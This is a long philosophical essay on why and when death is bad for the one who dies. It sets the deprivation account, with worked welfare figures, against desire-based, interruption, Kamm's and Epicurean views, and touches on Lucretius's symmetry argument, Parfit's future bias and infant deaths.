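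The entry also describes someone who decides to give you her winning lottery ticket but has a stroke and dies before handing it over. It is unclear whether her death harms you, even though you were very likely to get the money by then. Perhaps missing a good harms us only when it is important for us to have it. But if genius is not important to have, this would imply that taking it away from someone does no harm, which is implausible.

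Another response accepts that death may deprive us of an enormous amount of good, but denies that we should lament it in exact proportion. A person could have two attitudes to her death. One would depend on when she can reasonably expect to die, so a fatal illness at thirty would be far more distressing than one at ninety. The other would depend on all the good she believes her death rules out, including goods that are possible only in the widest sense. McMahan makes a similar point about a man who longs to travel to distant parts of the universe. His inability to go is a misfortune for him, but nobody pities him, because pity depends on what people can reasonably expect from life.

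If we separate the two attitudes, we no longer have to lower our estimate of a loss to match our feelings about it. The separation may not explain all of those feelings, since Rebello argues that if terror of death is appropriate, this gives some support to the view that annihilation is an evil in itself. It also doesn't settle which loss a doctor or government should count when deciding what to do.

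The size of the loss can depend heavily on which future we compare death with, as McMahan's version of the Faust story shows. Faust and his friend Fred are old men who have had equally long and good lives. Faust drinks an elixir that gives him the body of an eighteen-year-old, and on the first day of his new life a bus kills them both. McMahan thinks the death is worse for Faust, though Fred was also unfortunate never to get the elixir. If Fred would have lived another five years and Faust another sixty, at 8 points a year, Fred loses 40 points and Faust loses 480, a difference due entirely to the elixir. Anyone who puts a figure on an old person's death today therefore has to decide whether the future that person would have had includes treatments for ageing that do not yet exist.

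## When the harm occurs, and why we do not regret being born late

We can work out that dying at 25 cost Hilda 180 points without knowing when she was worse off for having died. Most misfortunes are easy to date. Someone who breaks a leg is worse off while it hurts and while she cannot walk. Death is harder, because before it happens Hilda is alive and well, and afterwards she does not exist. This is the part of Epicurus's case that Broome thought Nagel had not properly answered. Cyr, in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, takes a short version of the argument from the philosopher Jens Johansson:

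1. Whatever is bad for a person is bad for her at some time.
2. At no time is a person's death bad for her.
3. So her death is not bad for her.

A defender of the deprivation account has to either find a time or reject the first premise.

### At the moment of death, or before it

Julian Lamont argued in 1998 that a person suffers a deprivation at the moment an event ensures that she will not get a good she could otherwise have had. Her death can be that event, so the death and the harm happen together, a view philosophers call concurrentism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death objects that an infection can ensure that someone will be worse off before she is. If she catches flu on Monday and feels ill on Thursday, she is worse off on Thursday. Missed goods seem to be similar. If a woman takes a sedative in the morning and it makes her sleep through a party in the evening,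 she misses out in the evening, not when she swallows the pill. Lamont seems to have found when a loss becomes certain, which need not be when the victim is worse off.

George Pitcher suggested in 1984 that the harm comes before the death, a view known as priorism. Suppose a novelist wants in January to finish her book, but will die in March before she can. On Pitcher's view, she is already worse off in January because her death will thwart that desire. Her death makes it true that she will not finish the book, and this was true all along, although nobody knew it. Pitcher does not think that her death changes the past.

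Pitcher's view requires a desire theory of well-being, or at least a theory on which later events can affect how good an earlier time was. The novelist has the same pleasures and pains in January whether she dies in March or at ninety, so a hedonist must say she is equally well off then either way. But whether her desire to finish the book is satisfied depends on what happens later.

Many people find it hard to believe that a desire's later failure can make someone worse off beforehand. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Badness of Death* (2014) quotes Bradley's example that if he wanted yesterday that it not snow today, and it is snowing today, things were not going badly for him yesterday. The philosopher David Velleman makes a similar point about a person who had a hard childhood and later achieved everything she had hoped for. We might say that her adult life made up for her childhood, but not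 that it made the childhood any better.

A committed desire theorist could reject both judgments, but *Whole-Life Welfarism* (Bramble 2014) gives an example that is harder for her to answer. Luna dies before she has taken any interest in poetry. If she had lived, she would have come to love it and pursued it happily for years. Her death deprived her of this but thwarted no desire she ever had. Much of what a young person loses by dying is of this kind, so an account that counts only thwarted desires leaves out a large part of the loss.

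### After death

Bradley and Feit (2015), in *Comparative Harm, Creation and Death*, hold that death is bad for its victim after it happens. This view, called subsequentism, treats death like the flu and the sedative. It also fits the arithmetic. Take the future in which Hilda would have had 25 good years and then five bad ones. From what would have been her 25th birthday to her 50th, she is worse off by 8 points a year for being dead. For the next five years she is better off by 4 points a year. After that her death makes no difference, because she would have been dead anyway. The yearly differences add up to 200 − 20 = 180 points, the same as the total loss.

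To calculate these differences, we need a figure for Hilda's welfare in a year when she is dead. If it is zero, she is worse off by 8 − 0 = 8 points. If she has no welfare level at all, there is nothing to subtract from 8, so Bradley and Feit both have to hold that the dead have a welfare level of zero.

One difficulty is that Hilda seems unable to have any level of welfare once she no longer exists. Even if she still exists as a corpse, the corpse may rot away long before the years she would have enjoyed. Some philosophers reply that past people are as real as present ones but located elsewhere in time. If so, we can still refer to Socrates and truly say that he lacks joy. But a bag of concrete lacks joy too, and that does not give it a welfare level of zero. The Stanford entry argues that only something capable of faring well or badly can have a level of zero, and that neither concrete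 nor a dead person is capable of this.

Bradley points out that a living person can have zero well-being at a time simply because nothing is good or bad for her then. On his view, this requires only that she lack certain properties, and non-existent objects can lack them too.

Bramble replies that nobody has a welfare level of zero, not even the living. His example is Rip, who has a very happy childhood and adulthood, separated by a long period of unconsciousness. If the unconscious years counted as zeros and there were enough of them, Rip's average welfare would be extremely low. Bramble thinks it was clearly high, so he concludes that Rip had no welfare level in those years. He compares welfare with the volume of a radio, since turning the dial all the way down gives us no sound rather than a sound with zero volume.

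The example of Rip is not decisive, because it concerns averages and the deprivation account uses totals. Rip's total is the same whether we count his unconscious years as zeros or leave them out. Bramble's view also oddly implies that the woman who sleeps through her party is not worse off at any time. But Bradley still has to explain why Hilda gets a score and the concrete does not. Hilda, unlike the concrete, was once alive and could have been alive now, but those facts are about her history and possibilities, not about how she is doing now.

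### At no definite time, or at no time at all

Most readers take Nagel to mean that the harm of death has no definite time, since he wrote that the misfortune "cannot be so easily located". Cyr explains the idea by comparing time with space. A thief can harm me by stealing my bicycle while I am miles away, so perhaps an event can also harm me from a distance in time.

Lamont objected that this would make the harm an event that happens at no particular time. William Grey replied in 1999 that "indefinite" means only that the period has blurry edges, like the onset of baldness. This doesn't help much, because a period with blurry edges must still come before, during or after the death. Grey puts it after, so he has to explain how a dead person can be badly off.

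Nagel's words also fit the more radical view that the harm of death occurs at no particular time. He says we must be content to state that the man's life is over and that there will never be any more of it. That fact doesn't seem to have a date, any more than the fact that Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV.

Feldman developed this thought in 1991. He argued that if someone's lifetime welfare is lower than it would have been had he not died when he did, this is true at all times, just as it is always true that 6 is less than 7. His critics objected that he had explained when a statement about the dead person is true, rather than when that person is worse off.

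One can accept the complaint and grant that the dead person is not worse off at any time. Johansson named this view atemporalism. An atemporalist rejects the first premise of the timing argument and holds that death is bad for a person because it makes her life as a whole worse.

Bradley worries that this makes death too different from other harms. An injury is bad because it makes someone worse off at particular times. If death is bad for a different kind of reason, it may be impossible to say whether a given injury is worse than a given death. Bramble answers that injury and death are both bad because they lower the victim's lifetime welfare. The injury also makes her worse off on particular days, but in his view that isn't what makes it bad.

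Bramble takes this further, arguing that one more short, mild headache may not affect how good a person's whole life is, and that if it doesn't, the headache is not bad at all. This is hard to believe, but an atemporalist does not have to accept it. She can say the headache is bad while it lasts and still use lifetime welfare to compare headaches, injuries and deaths.

This seems to be the best answer for someone who holds the deprivation account. The account compares whole lives, so it doesn't need to say when the harm occurs. Accepting this answer does mean giving up the natural assumption that anyone who suffers a misfortune must suffer it at some time. An Epicurean can insist on that assumption, but she can't support it just by pointing to pains and illnesses. They occur at particular times, but they also lower lifetime welfare, so they fit either view.

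### Lucretius's mirror

Even if the harm of death need not occur at a particular time, it may matter whether the missing years come at the beginning of a life or at the end. Lucretius wrote that nature shows us the ages before our birth as a mirror of the time after our death, and that we find nothing grim in them.

If Lucretius's comparison is meant to show that not existing is nothing to dread, a defender of the deprivation account can agree, as Nagel did. But the comparison also suggests an argument against the account. A life can be longer because it ends later or because it begins earlier. If an early death is bad because the person misses good years, a late birth should be bad for the same reason. Yet almost nobody is upset that they missed good years by being born late. So perhaps missing good years is not what makes death bad.

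The argument depends on what would have happened after an earlier birth. If Hilda had been born in an earlier decade and still died at 25, she would have gained nothing. An earlier birth gives her extra years only if the date of her death stays roughly the same. This is unrealistic for people who die of old age, since someone born thirty years sooner would normally have grown old thirty years sooner. It is more realistic when an earthquake kills a woman of twenty. If she had been born twenty years earlier, she might have had forty years of life before the earthquake. Yet her friends would say she died too young, and would hardly think to say she was born too late.

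Nagel replied that anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. His reason was that one person's possible lives can branch from a common beginning but cannot start from different beginnings and merge.

Nozick's spores were meant to show that this may not always be true, and John Martin Fischer gives a more realistic example, a fertilised egg that someone freezes and then thaws many years later. Fertility clinics do freeze embryos, and the person who develops from one could apparently have been born sooner if someone had thawed it sooner. Nagel's reply implies that a woman who came from an embryo frozen for twenty years may have lost twenty years of life, while her neighbour, conceived in the usual way, lost none. But the first woman doesn't seem to have any more to grieve over than her neighbour does.

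Frederik Kaufman tries to rescue Nagel's reply by distinguishing two senses of "person". In the thin sense, a person is whatever makes someone the same individual over time, perhaps a brain or a soul. In the thick sense, a person is someone with particular memories, attachments and traits. The woman from the frozen embryo might have existed earlier in the thin sense, but with a different upbringing, friends and memories, she would not have been the same person in the thick sense. Kaufman thinks the losses that matter to us are those of the thick person, who can be deprived of more life by death but could not have gained any by being born earlier.

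Cyr objects that we often regret losses that shaped who someone became. A child who never gets a decent education has suffered a misfortune, even if good schools would have given her a very different character and memories. This seems right, and Kaufman will have difficulty explaining why missing an education is a misfortune but missing the years before birth is not.

Feldman instead suggests that we keep the view that early death is bad and try to see late birth as bad too. Cyr admits that he has no conclusive argument against this, but he finds it hard to believe that not existing before his birth was bad for him.

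### Parfit's bias towards the future

Derek Parfit, whose work Nagel mentioned when he doubted his own reply, asked us to imagine waking up in a hospital. Surgeons have to perform your operation without anaesthetic, and afterwards they give patients a drug that makes them forget it. You can't remember whether you have had yours. The nurse says that either you had a ten-hour operation yesterday or you will have a one-hour operation tomorrow, and goes to check which. Parfit would hope that he had the ten-hour operation, even though his life would then contain more pain, and he expects most of us to agree.

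Parfit thought we have a similar bias about good things, and would rather have them ahead of us than behind us. If so, this would explain why we mind death more than late birth. He did not think the bias was good for us, because someone without it would be less troubled near the end of her life. Her past pleasures would comfort her as much as pleasures to come.

Anthony Brueckner and Fischer used this idea to defend the deprivation account in 1986. They thought Parfit's point about pain was not enough, because we feel pain but not death, so they used an example about pleasure. A drug gives you an hour of intense pleasure and then makes you forget it. You would rather learn that you will take it tomorrow than that you took it yesterday. They concluded that death deprives us of something we care about, while a late birth deprives us only of something "to which we are indifferent".

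Lucretius could agree that we feel this way and reply that we shouldn't. After criticism from Feldman and Johansson, Fischer and Brueckner revised their view to say that death is bad for a person because it deprives her of pleasant experiences that it is rational for her to care about. On this view, being born late is not bad for her, because it is not rational for her to care about pleasures she might have had before she came into existence.

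Johansson objects that this brings in something irrelevant. Suppose that someone escapes being tortured, and for some reason it is not rational for her to care about the torture she escaped. Escaping was still good for her, as long as the torture would have made her life worse and it would have been rational for her to care about it if it had happened. By the same reasoning, missing a pleasure can be bad for someone even if it is not rational for her to care about missing it.

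The dispute that followed was about whether this example makes sense. Cyr, in *Rationally Not Caring about Torture*, argued that it does not. He thought it could be rational for the woman not to care about torture only if she would not feel pain or would not mind it. But then it would also not be rational for her to care about the torture if it happened.

Duncan Purves replied that Cyr had assumed too much. Cyr seemed to rely on the principle that if it is rational to care about an event at one time, in one possible situation, it is rational to care about it at other times and in other situations. A person born earlier would have had good reason to care about the pleasures of her early years. On that principle, we should care about having missed such pleasures, which Fischer and Brueckner deny.

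In *Death's Badness and Time-Relativity*, Cyr rejects the principle. He gives the example of Fernando, who dislikes hoppy beer but comes to enjoy it years later. It is now rational for Fernando to care about having a hoppy beer, but it was not when he disliked it. Cyr says he needs only a weaker principle about present and future events. That principle would cover Susan's torture but not pleasures before our birth, which are in the past.

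Johansson (2017), in *Asymmetry and Incoherence*, defends the example in another way. He suggests that it may be rational to care about torture only if it is fairly likely to happen. On that view, it is not rational for Susan to care about her torture, because it is unlikely, but it would be if she were going to be tortured. He adds that the example would make his point even if it were incoherent. Escaping is good for Susan because she avoids suffering, and whether it is rational for her to care about that suffering adds nothing to the explanation.

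Johansson seems right about this. He also points out that Fischer and Brueckner have replaced the standard deprivation account rather than saved it, since their version also depends on what the person has reason to care about. Cyr still thinks their account best captures how people ordinarily think about death. It may, but a bias can explain why we feel so differently about two losses without making either loss smaller.

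The Stanford entry offers another explanation, which doesn't depend on a bias about pleasure. People have plans, which they can only carry out in the future. More years at the beginning of a life would not have helped anyone finish what she is doing now. That gives us a reason to care more about the future, but past years still have value. If we had to die tomorrow, most of us would rather have lived a thousand glorious years than fifty.

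### What people prefer when psychologists ask them

Whether people are indifferent to past pleasures is partly a question for psychology. For *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future* (2021), Greene, Latham and colleagues recruited 931 people in the United States through an online marketplace and analysed the answers of 813. Each participant read one of eight versions of a story about an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage. In one version, the ship serves bland food except on one day, when it serves the astronaut's favourite meal. She wakes up unable to remember whether she has had it. Participants rated how strongly they would prefer to learn that the meal came yesterday or that it would come tomorrow. In other versions, the meal is the one she most dislikes.

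Most participants wanted their own favourite meal to be in the future and their most disliked meal to be in the past. A majority had the same preferences on behalf of another astronaut, Freddie. For bad events that the astronaut would not experience, such as someone on Earth releasing embarrassing photographs, participants were split on whether they preferred the event to be over.

The experimental result about Freddie matters because it suggests that a bias towards the future might explain why we mourn other people's early deaths and not their late births. Parfit thought that we have no such bias about other people. He imagined an exile who hears that his dying mother faces months of pain, and then learns that she has already suffered and died. Parfit reported that the correction would not comfort him. If everyone felt that way, the bias could not explain why we mourn only the early deaths.

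But someone can prefer a future meal to an identical past one without being indifferent to the past. To test for indifference, researchers have to make the past event larger than the future one. Greene, Latham and colleagues report in *How Much Do We Discount Past Pleasures?* that people will accept more pain in the past to avoid a smaller amount in the future. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* describes a preference for a future event over a past one that was twice as pleasurable.

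Other experiments suggest the opposite. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, review a study in which adults chose between being someone who had just had a pleasant or painful experience and someone who was about to have one. When the experiences were equal, they preferred pleasure in the future and pain in the past, but they typically gave up this preference as soon as the amount of past pleasure or pain was larger.

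Memory may explain some of the disagreement. In a later study, adults had to choose between ten painful events in the past and one in the future. If they would never remember the past events, most hoped for the ten past ones. If their memories were about to return, they showed no clear preference. Past pain is easier to dismiss when people will never remember it, which may be why Parfit's example is so persuasive.

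None of these studies asked about birth or death, and how people feel about a missed meal is weak evidence of how they feel about a missed decade of life. But the studies do cast doubt on the assumption that everyone treats past pleasures as worthless, which Brueckner and Fischer's original argument required. They can't show whether a bias towards the future is rational. Philosophers disagree about that too, and some think the bias is rationally permissible but not required.

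Defenders of the deprivation account can answer Lucretius more simply if they follow Feldman and accept that a late birth can be a real loss. They then have to say that our lack of regret is a poor guide to how much we have lost. This weakens the case for the account, because part of its appeal is that it seems to match our feelings about deaths like those of Keats and Tolstoy. If our feelings are unreliable about births, a critic can ask why we should trust them about deaths. The difficulty matters much less for practical decisions, because a doctor can sometimes extend a patient's life but nobody can make it start earlier.

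## Rival accounts: thwarted desires, interrupted projects and no harm at all

A novelist who dies with her book half written misses the good years she would have had and fails to do something she badly wanted to do. On the deprivation account, the unfinished book matters only so far as finishing it would have made her life better. Some philosophers think instead that death is bad mainly because it thwarts desires and interrupts projects people already have. Frances Kamm thinks it is bad in several ways at once. Present-day Epicureans think it is not bad for its victim at all, or not bad enough to fear. All but the Epicureans agree that the novelist's death is a great misfortune, but they disagree about the deaths of babies, the very old and people who have lost the wish to live.

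### Desires that give a reason to go on

The best-known desire-based account comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams, in his 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case". Williams argued that someone who wants a thing has a reason to resist whatever would stop her getting it, and death would stop her getting a great deal. But some desires give her no reason to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death describes a woman who wants to die, but who may still want food and clothing if she has to go on living. Williams calls desires like hers for food and clothing conditional. A father may want his daughter to have a good start in life whether or not he will be alive. This desire gives him a reason to survive, because he can help her if he does, and Williams calls it categorical.

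Gorman's *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* sets out Williams's argument that some desires must be categorical. A person can seriously consider suicide and decide against it. The desire that moves her cannot depend on the assumption that she will be alive, because she is deciding whether to stay alive. That desire need not be grand or even definite, and no one needs a single project to live for. Most people have many connected projects, and would lose their reason to go on only if they lost most of them.

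On this view, a death is bad for a person to the extent that it thwarts her categorical desires. A person has no desires to thwart before she is born, so the view also explains why nobody regrets being born late, without appealing to a bias about time.

### Elina Makropulos and the boredom of living forever

Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, is a 342-year-old singer. An elixir gave her three extra centuries, but nothing interests her any more, and she refuses another dose. Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would lose interest in life too. In his view, an early death is a misfortune because it thwarts our categorical desires, but it is good that we are mortal, because we would eventually run out of such desires.

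Williams's argument depends on a dilemma about character. He thinks a person's character is closely tied to the range of experiences she has had and is disposed to seek, and that this range is finite. If she keeps her character, she will eventually have done everything she cares about. If she changes it and acquires new desires, he doubts that the person who lives on is clearly her, or that the later life has enough to do with her present aims to give her a reason to want it.

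The philosopher Aaron Smuts objects that people already lead lives of this kind, taking up new interests as the old ones fade. John Martin Fischer adds that ordinary lives contain plenty of boredom and are still worth living, so it is unclear why an endless life would have to be absorbing at every moment. Gorman thinks Fischer has misread Williams, who was worried about a person's permanent reaction to having nothing left to live for, not about passing boredom.

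This is a fair reply to Fischer, but Smuts's point is harder to answer. A twenty-year-old dancer can be glad to hear that she will be absorbed in gardening at sixty, even if gardens bore her now. The Stanford entry argues that it is reasonable to want to develop and satisfy desires one doesn't yet have, and that a gradual change of interests is very different from annihilation. Williams said only that it would be unclear whether the changed person was the same one. In other work he defended the view that a person's identity depends on her body, which implies that new interests alone would not make her a different person.

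Another reply works even if a person's character never changes. Greene (2017) argues in *Value in Very Long Lives* that an experience becomes stale because we remember having had it before. Someone who has forgotten an excellent meal can order the same dish at the same restaurant and enjoy it as if for the first time. Living longer does not by itself improve anyone's memory, so immortals need not be "learning nothing and forgetting nothing", as Williams imagined them. If their recent memories stay fairly clear and older ones slowly fade, as ours do, they could repeat their favourite experiences every few hundred years without noticing.

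Greene also points out that doctors treat depression, which often involves a loss of categorical desires, by changing the patient's brain, and nobody thinks this turns the patient into someone else. So Williams has to show that nobody could stay the same person for centuries without getting bored, not just that people tend to get bored over that time if nobody intervenes. Greene finds no successful argument for the stronger claim.

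Much may depend on temperament. Nagel, who could not imagine getting tired of life, wondered whether Williams was more easily bored. Gorman's middle position is that a few people with the right psychology might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This is sensible advice about an immortality that nobody could end, but it is less persuasive about a very long life that has to be renewed with each dose, like Elina's, since she was able to refuse the second one.

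Even if Williams is right, his argument does not count against the deprivation account. If everything after age 342 would be unbearable, the account also implies that dying at 342 is no loss. Williams and Nagel disagree about what a very long future would contain, and the account is compatible with either view.

### Interrupted projects

David Furley, in 1986, and later Martha Nussbaum argued that death harms people by cutting short their projects. Furley thought of a human life as a kind of narrative, connected by plans that take years to carry out. Nussbaum, drawing on Aristotle, thinks that living well depends on pursuing and completing things worth doing for their own sake. Demirli (2025), in *The Cost of Dying*, restates their view, the interruption account, and combines it with Nagel's.

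According to Demirli, a death can be bad on either account without being bad on the other. If a very ill woman has only suffering ahead, death deprives her of no future goods, but it still interrupts work she values. A man who lives from day to day has no projects to interrupt, but death still deprives him of good days.

The woman's case is less clear. If finishing her work would have been good for her, then her future contained something good, which we can weigh against the suffering on the deprivation account. Her future contained nothing good only if we assume that pleasure is the only good. The accounts do disagree about the man, and the deprivation account gives the better answer. It is hard to believe that a cheerful man is unharmed when a bus kills him, just because he had no plans.

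The interruption account also has trouble with projects that other people finish. Suppose a mother cares more than anything about raising her baby daughter to be happy. She dies, and a foster family raises the girl exactly as the mother would have wished. If death is bad because it makes our projects fail, this death was hardly bad.

Demirli replies that the mother wanted to raise her daughter herself, not just to have somebody do it. Demirli borrows from David Lewis's story about two gods who know every general fact about the world, though neither knows which god he is. Lewis used it to show that some knowledge is essentially first-personal. Demirli extends the idea from knowledge to facts, and distinguishes the fact that the child grew up happy, which the foster family can secure, from the mother's own achievement in raising her, which they cannot.

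The gods are probably unnecessary, since any parent understands the difference. But the repair brings the interruption account very close to the deprivation account. The mother has missed years of bringing up her daughter, which would have been among the best things in her life. Demirli welcomes this result and concludes that death does two kinds of harm, by taking away future goods and by taking away personal achievements. If achievement is one of the goods of life, adding the two harms together counts it twice.

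### Luna, newborns and cats

Luna, who died before she took any interest in poetry, is a problem for both Williams and Furley because she had no desire for poetry that death could thwart and no project that death could interrupt.

Williams could reply that a categorical desire can be very vague. Perhaps Luna wanted an interesting life, and poetry would have been part of it. This reply probably works for most adults. Another reply is to count the desires she would have had if she had lived. Bramble describes a theory on which one life is better than another if it contains a greater balance of satisfied over frustrated desires. Luna's death did lower her lifetime welfare on that theory. But anyone who says this has given up the desire-based account for the deprivation account, adding only that satisfied desires are what make a life good.

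A newborn wants milk and warmth but has no idea of a future, so she lacks even vague desires about it. On the desire-based account, her death is hardly bad for her, if it is bad at all, and the same is true of a cat's. A reviewer of Kamm's *Almost Over* (2020), a book about ageing and death, takes a similar view in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. The reviewer thinks death is bad only when it takes away future goods that the victim already wants. On this view, death is not bad for an embryo, a cat, or a patient with Alzheimer's disease who still has pleasures ahead but no longer has a coherent life.

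Many people will accept that the rule excludes the embryo, but it also seems to exclude newborns, which far fewer will accept. The life comparative account has the opposite problem, because it makes a newborn's death worse for her than almost any other death. McMahan designed his time-relative interest account to avoid both extremes.

Another problem with tying the harm of death to our desires is that we could escape the harm by getting rid of the desires. The novelist could train herself to want only that her book succeed if she lives. The Stanford entry calls this "thanatizing" one's desires. If she did it thoroughly enough, her death would thwart nothing, and by Williams's rule it would not be bad for her. But death would still prevent her from forming new desires and satisfying them. And to be completely safe, she would have to avoid caring about anything that might have made her life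 better, which could be as bad for her as the harm she was trying to avoid.

### Kamm on life being all over

Nagel admitted that lost possibilities did not fully explain what troubles people about permanent nothingness, and Kamm tries to say what is missing. In *Almost Over* she imagines Limbo Man, who has one good year left. He can have it now and then die, or spend a century in a coma, wake up for his good year and then die. He prefers the coma. Each option gives him one good year, so the life comparative account ranks them equally. If his preference is reasonable, it must be because the coma delays the point at which his life is all over. Kamm concludes that death is bad partly because it is the end of everything for the person, whatever else it takes away. She calls this view Alloverism.

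The Notre Dame reviewer thinks Limbo Man is making a mistake. If everything on earth stopped for a hundred years and then carried on where it had left off, his last year would be exactly the same, only later, and he would never know. There seems to be no reason to want that. This is convincing about delay, but Kamm can still say that the end is bad whenever it comes. In that case, the end is presumably equally bad for everyone who dies, so its badness cannot help us decide which of two deaths is worse. It could make a difference only to someone who had a chance of never dying.

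Kamm also lists what she calls insult factors. Death happens to someone who already exists, destroys them, takes away something they had, and ends all hope of a good future. Being born late does none of these things, which may explain why we resent death but not being born late.

Kamm's most controversial claim is that death is less bad for someone the better their life has been, a view she calls Willhavehadism. She compares a person of 20 who loses five good years with a person of 50 who loses twenty. A review of *Almost Over* in *Mind* (2024) calls the younger one Tom and the older one Filippa. On the deprivation account, Filippa's death is four times as bad for her as Tom's is for him. Kamm thinks Tom's death is worse, and that we should save him if we could save only one of them.

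The *Mind* reviewer replies that we may want to save Tom because he is worse off, having had so little life, and benefits to the worse off matter more. If Tom would gain only one day and Filippa twenty years, we ought to save Filippa. So our judgment about whom to rescue does not show that Tom's death is worse for him, because it may show only that he has had a worse life. The reviewer adds that the two views never disagree when one person is choosing between dying now and living longer, because more good life is better on both.

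Cholbi (2022), in *Review, F.M. Kamm, Almost Over*, sees some merit in the idea that the past matters, but suggests that it has the opposite effect. He thinks it plausible that a person loses more by dying if her life has realised more of its potential. Since two philosophers who think the past matters disagree about whether a good past makes death better or worse, it is probably safer to leave the past out when measuring how bad a death is. It can still count when we decide who has the stronger claim to help.

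### Present-day Epicureans

Rosenbaum's later defence of Epicurus is more conciliatory than his first. As Demirli explains, Rosenbaum distinguishes two ways of valuing things. Something is bad for a person in the concrete way only if it affects her condition, but a fact about her can be bad for her in the factual way even if it never affects her. The fact that Schubert died young can therefore be bad for him in the factual way, even though being dead is not bad for him in the concrete way, so Nagel and Epicurus need not contradict each other. Rosenbaum adds that most people care much more about concrete harms, such as pain, than about harms they never feel.

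Demirli answers that a harm can be real even if people do not worry about it, and gives the example of Maupassant's story "The Necklace". A woman loses a borrowed diamond necklace and spends ten years in poverty paying for a replacement, only to learn that the original was worthless. Those years would have harmed her just as much if she had never found out. But she felt the poverty, so Broome's lottery winner is a better example. People probably also care more about missing things than the objection assumes. A patient who agrees to chemotherapy accepts months of suffering to avoid missing years of life.

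An Epicurean may say that this is the attitude Epicurus wanted to change. Steven Luper accused the Epicureans of being as indifferent to life as to death. According to *Love It or Leave It*, a study of Lucretius, Rosenbaum replied that they valued life and that their philosophy was meant to revise ordinary beliefs. But if an Epicurean steps back from the kerb so that she can go on enjoying her life, she seems to think that missing the rest of it would be worse.

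David Suits attacks the desire-based account. He argues that we have no reason to care whether our desires come true once we no longer have them, and the dead have no desires. His argument has some plausibility, since, as Bramble remarks, nobody would try to hurt an enemy by thwarting a desire that the enemy has since lost. Parfit replied that only some desires are conditional on our continuing to have them. A child who wants to be an astronaut when she grows up probably does not mind if she later changes her mind. But David Hume wanted his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* to appear after his death, so he can't have wanted this only on the condition that he would still want it then.

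*Morality and the Human Condition, #26* (2020) extends the argument from desires to interests in general. On this argument, defeating someone's interests harms her, but death removes her interests and so leaves none to defeat. This may be a problem for Williams's account, but the deprivation account does not require that death frustrate anyone. In Nagel's example, an injury leaves a man with the mind of a contented infant. He too has lost his adult interests, and nothing frustrates him, yet few people would deny that the injury harmed him.

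Rubio's argument in *Death's Shadow Lightened* (2021) may be the best Epicurean one, because Rubio grants that death deprives people of good things. Rubio compares "harm" to "tall". A six-foot basketball player is very tall on a team of nine-year-olds but short in the NBA. Similarly, almost any disadvantage can count as a harm in some context. A critic of Epicurus has to find a harm great enough to explain why people have surgery to postpone death and why courts reserve the death penalty for the worst crimes. Rubio argues that deprivation is only an opportunity cost, like missing a concert to go to an art exhibition.

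Four cases are meant to show that this isn't enough:

- An epidemic kills everyone in a remote village, whom nobody else will miss.
- Some card players have a 90% chance of winning millions from a casino, but they lose, and go on to lead middling lives instead of excellent ones.
- A pension fund loses money and cuts its payments by a fifteenth.
- Hackers shut down a dating website for a day, and many people never meet the partners who would have made them happy.

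We assume that the total loss of good is the same in each case. The epidemic still seems much the worst, and we would prevent it if we could prevent only one. Draper's suggestion that only goods we could reasonably expect count as losses doesn't explain this, because the card players and the pensioners had every reason to expect the money.

A deprivationist can explain our choice without saying that death is a special kind of harm. Suppose the villagers and the card players are all 30 and have had lives worth 4 points a year. Each villager loses forty more years at 4 points, or 160 points. Each card player will get those forty years at 4 points instead of 8, so he also loses 160. But the villager's whole life comes to 120 points and the card player's to 280. If it matters more to help people who are worse off, as it seemed to with Tom and Filippa, we should save the villagers even though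 the individual losses are equal. In the pension and dating website cases, the losses are also spread over many people who keep most of what they have.

Rubio could reply that this explains whom we should save but not why anyone should be afraid. If losing 160 points at a casino is no reason for terror, it is hard to see why losing 160 points by dying should be. Bradley distinguishes how bad something is for a person from what it is rational for her to feel about it, so he can allow that even a very grave harm may not merit concern. Rubio still finds it odd that equal losses should call for different responses, and a deprivationist who agrees may have to admit that people dread death too much or take their other losses too lightly. But few other misfortunes deprive a young person of nearly as much as death does, and a difference in degree can matter enormously, as it does between a stubbed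 toe and torture. The deprivation account can also explain the surgical patient, who puts up with the operation for the sake of the extra years and so treats death as an opportunity cost.

### Four deaths compared

The accounts are easiest to compare when applied to particular people. Suppose four people die. A newborn would otherwise have had eighty good years, and a 25-year-old with many plans would have had fifty-five. A contented woman of 90, who had done most of what she wanted to do, would have had three. A man of 45 with severe depression, who wanted to die, would have had one more bad year and then, after recovering, thirty-four good ones.

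If a good year is worth 8 points and the year of depression −4, the life comparative account gives a definite figure for each death. The other accounts give only rough answers, and Kamm does not say how much weight each of her factors has. On every account except the Epicurean one, the 25-year-old's death is very bad.

The depressed man is the hardest case for Williams's desire-based account. If his illness has taken away his categorical desires, his death thwarts none. Yet a doctor treats him largely for the sake of the life he will want once he is well, and the account leaves that life out.

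| Account | Newborn | 25-year-old with plans | Contented 90-year-old | Man who wants to die but would have recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprivation account, in its life comparative form | Worst of the four (640 points) | Very bad (440 points) | Slightly bad (24 points) | Very bad (268 points) |
| Desire-based account | Hardly bad, if at all | Very bad | Slightly bad at most | Not bad, unless some categorical desires remain |
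| Interruption account | Not bad | Very bad | Slightly bad at most | Bad only if he still has projects he values |
| Kamm's factors together | Very bad, with the most to lose and the least life already lived | Very bad | Bad, but less so after a long and good life | Bad |
| Epicurean view | Not bad | Not bad | Not bad | Not bad |

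## Why an infant's death may be a smaller loss: the time-relative interest account

On the life comparative account, the newborn's death is the worst of the four just compared, and the worst time to die is just after a life begins. McMahan rejects this in *Early Death and Later Suffering*. He thinks we begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, some time between 22 and 28 weeks after conception. If so, the account implies that death is a greater misfortune for a 28-week-old fetus than for a teenage girl, and that we have more reason to save the fetus, effects on other people aside.

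Bradley accepts the implication, and in *The Worst Time to Die* (2008) he holds that death is typically worse for its victim the earlier it comes. The best evidence that most people disagree is how they respond to miscarriage. Many people believe that we begin to exist at conception, and on McMahan's conservative estimate two of every three human conceptions end in a natural death before birth. Anyone who thought each of these deaths was as bad as the death of a child would see a continuing catastrophe. In *Age and Death* (2015), Millum cites 1,118,000 miscarriages and stillbirths in the United States in 2008, against about 2.5 million other deaths. Yet the federal institute for child health spent only a small part of its $1.3 billion budget on research into preventing miscarriage.

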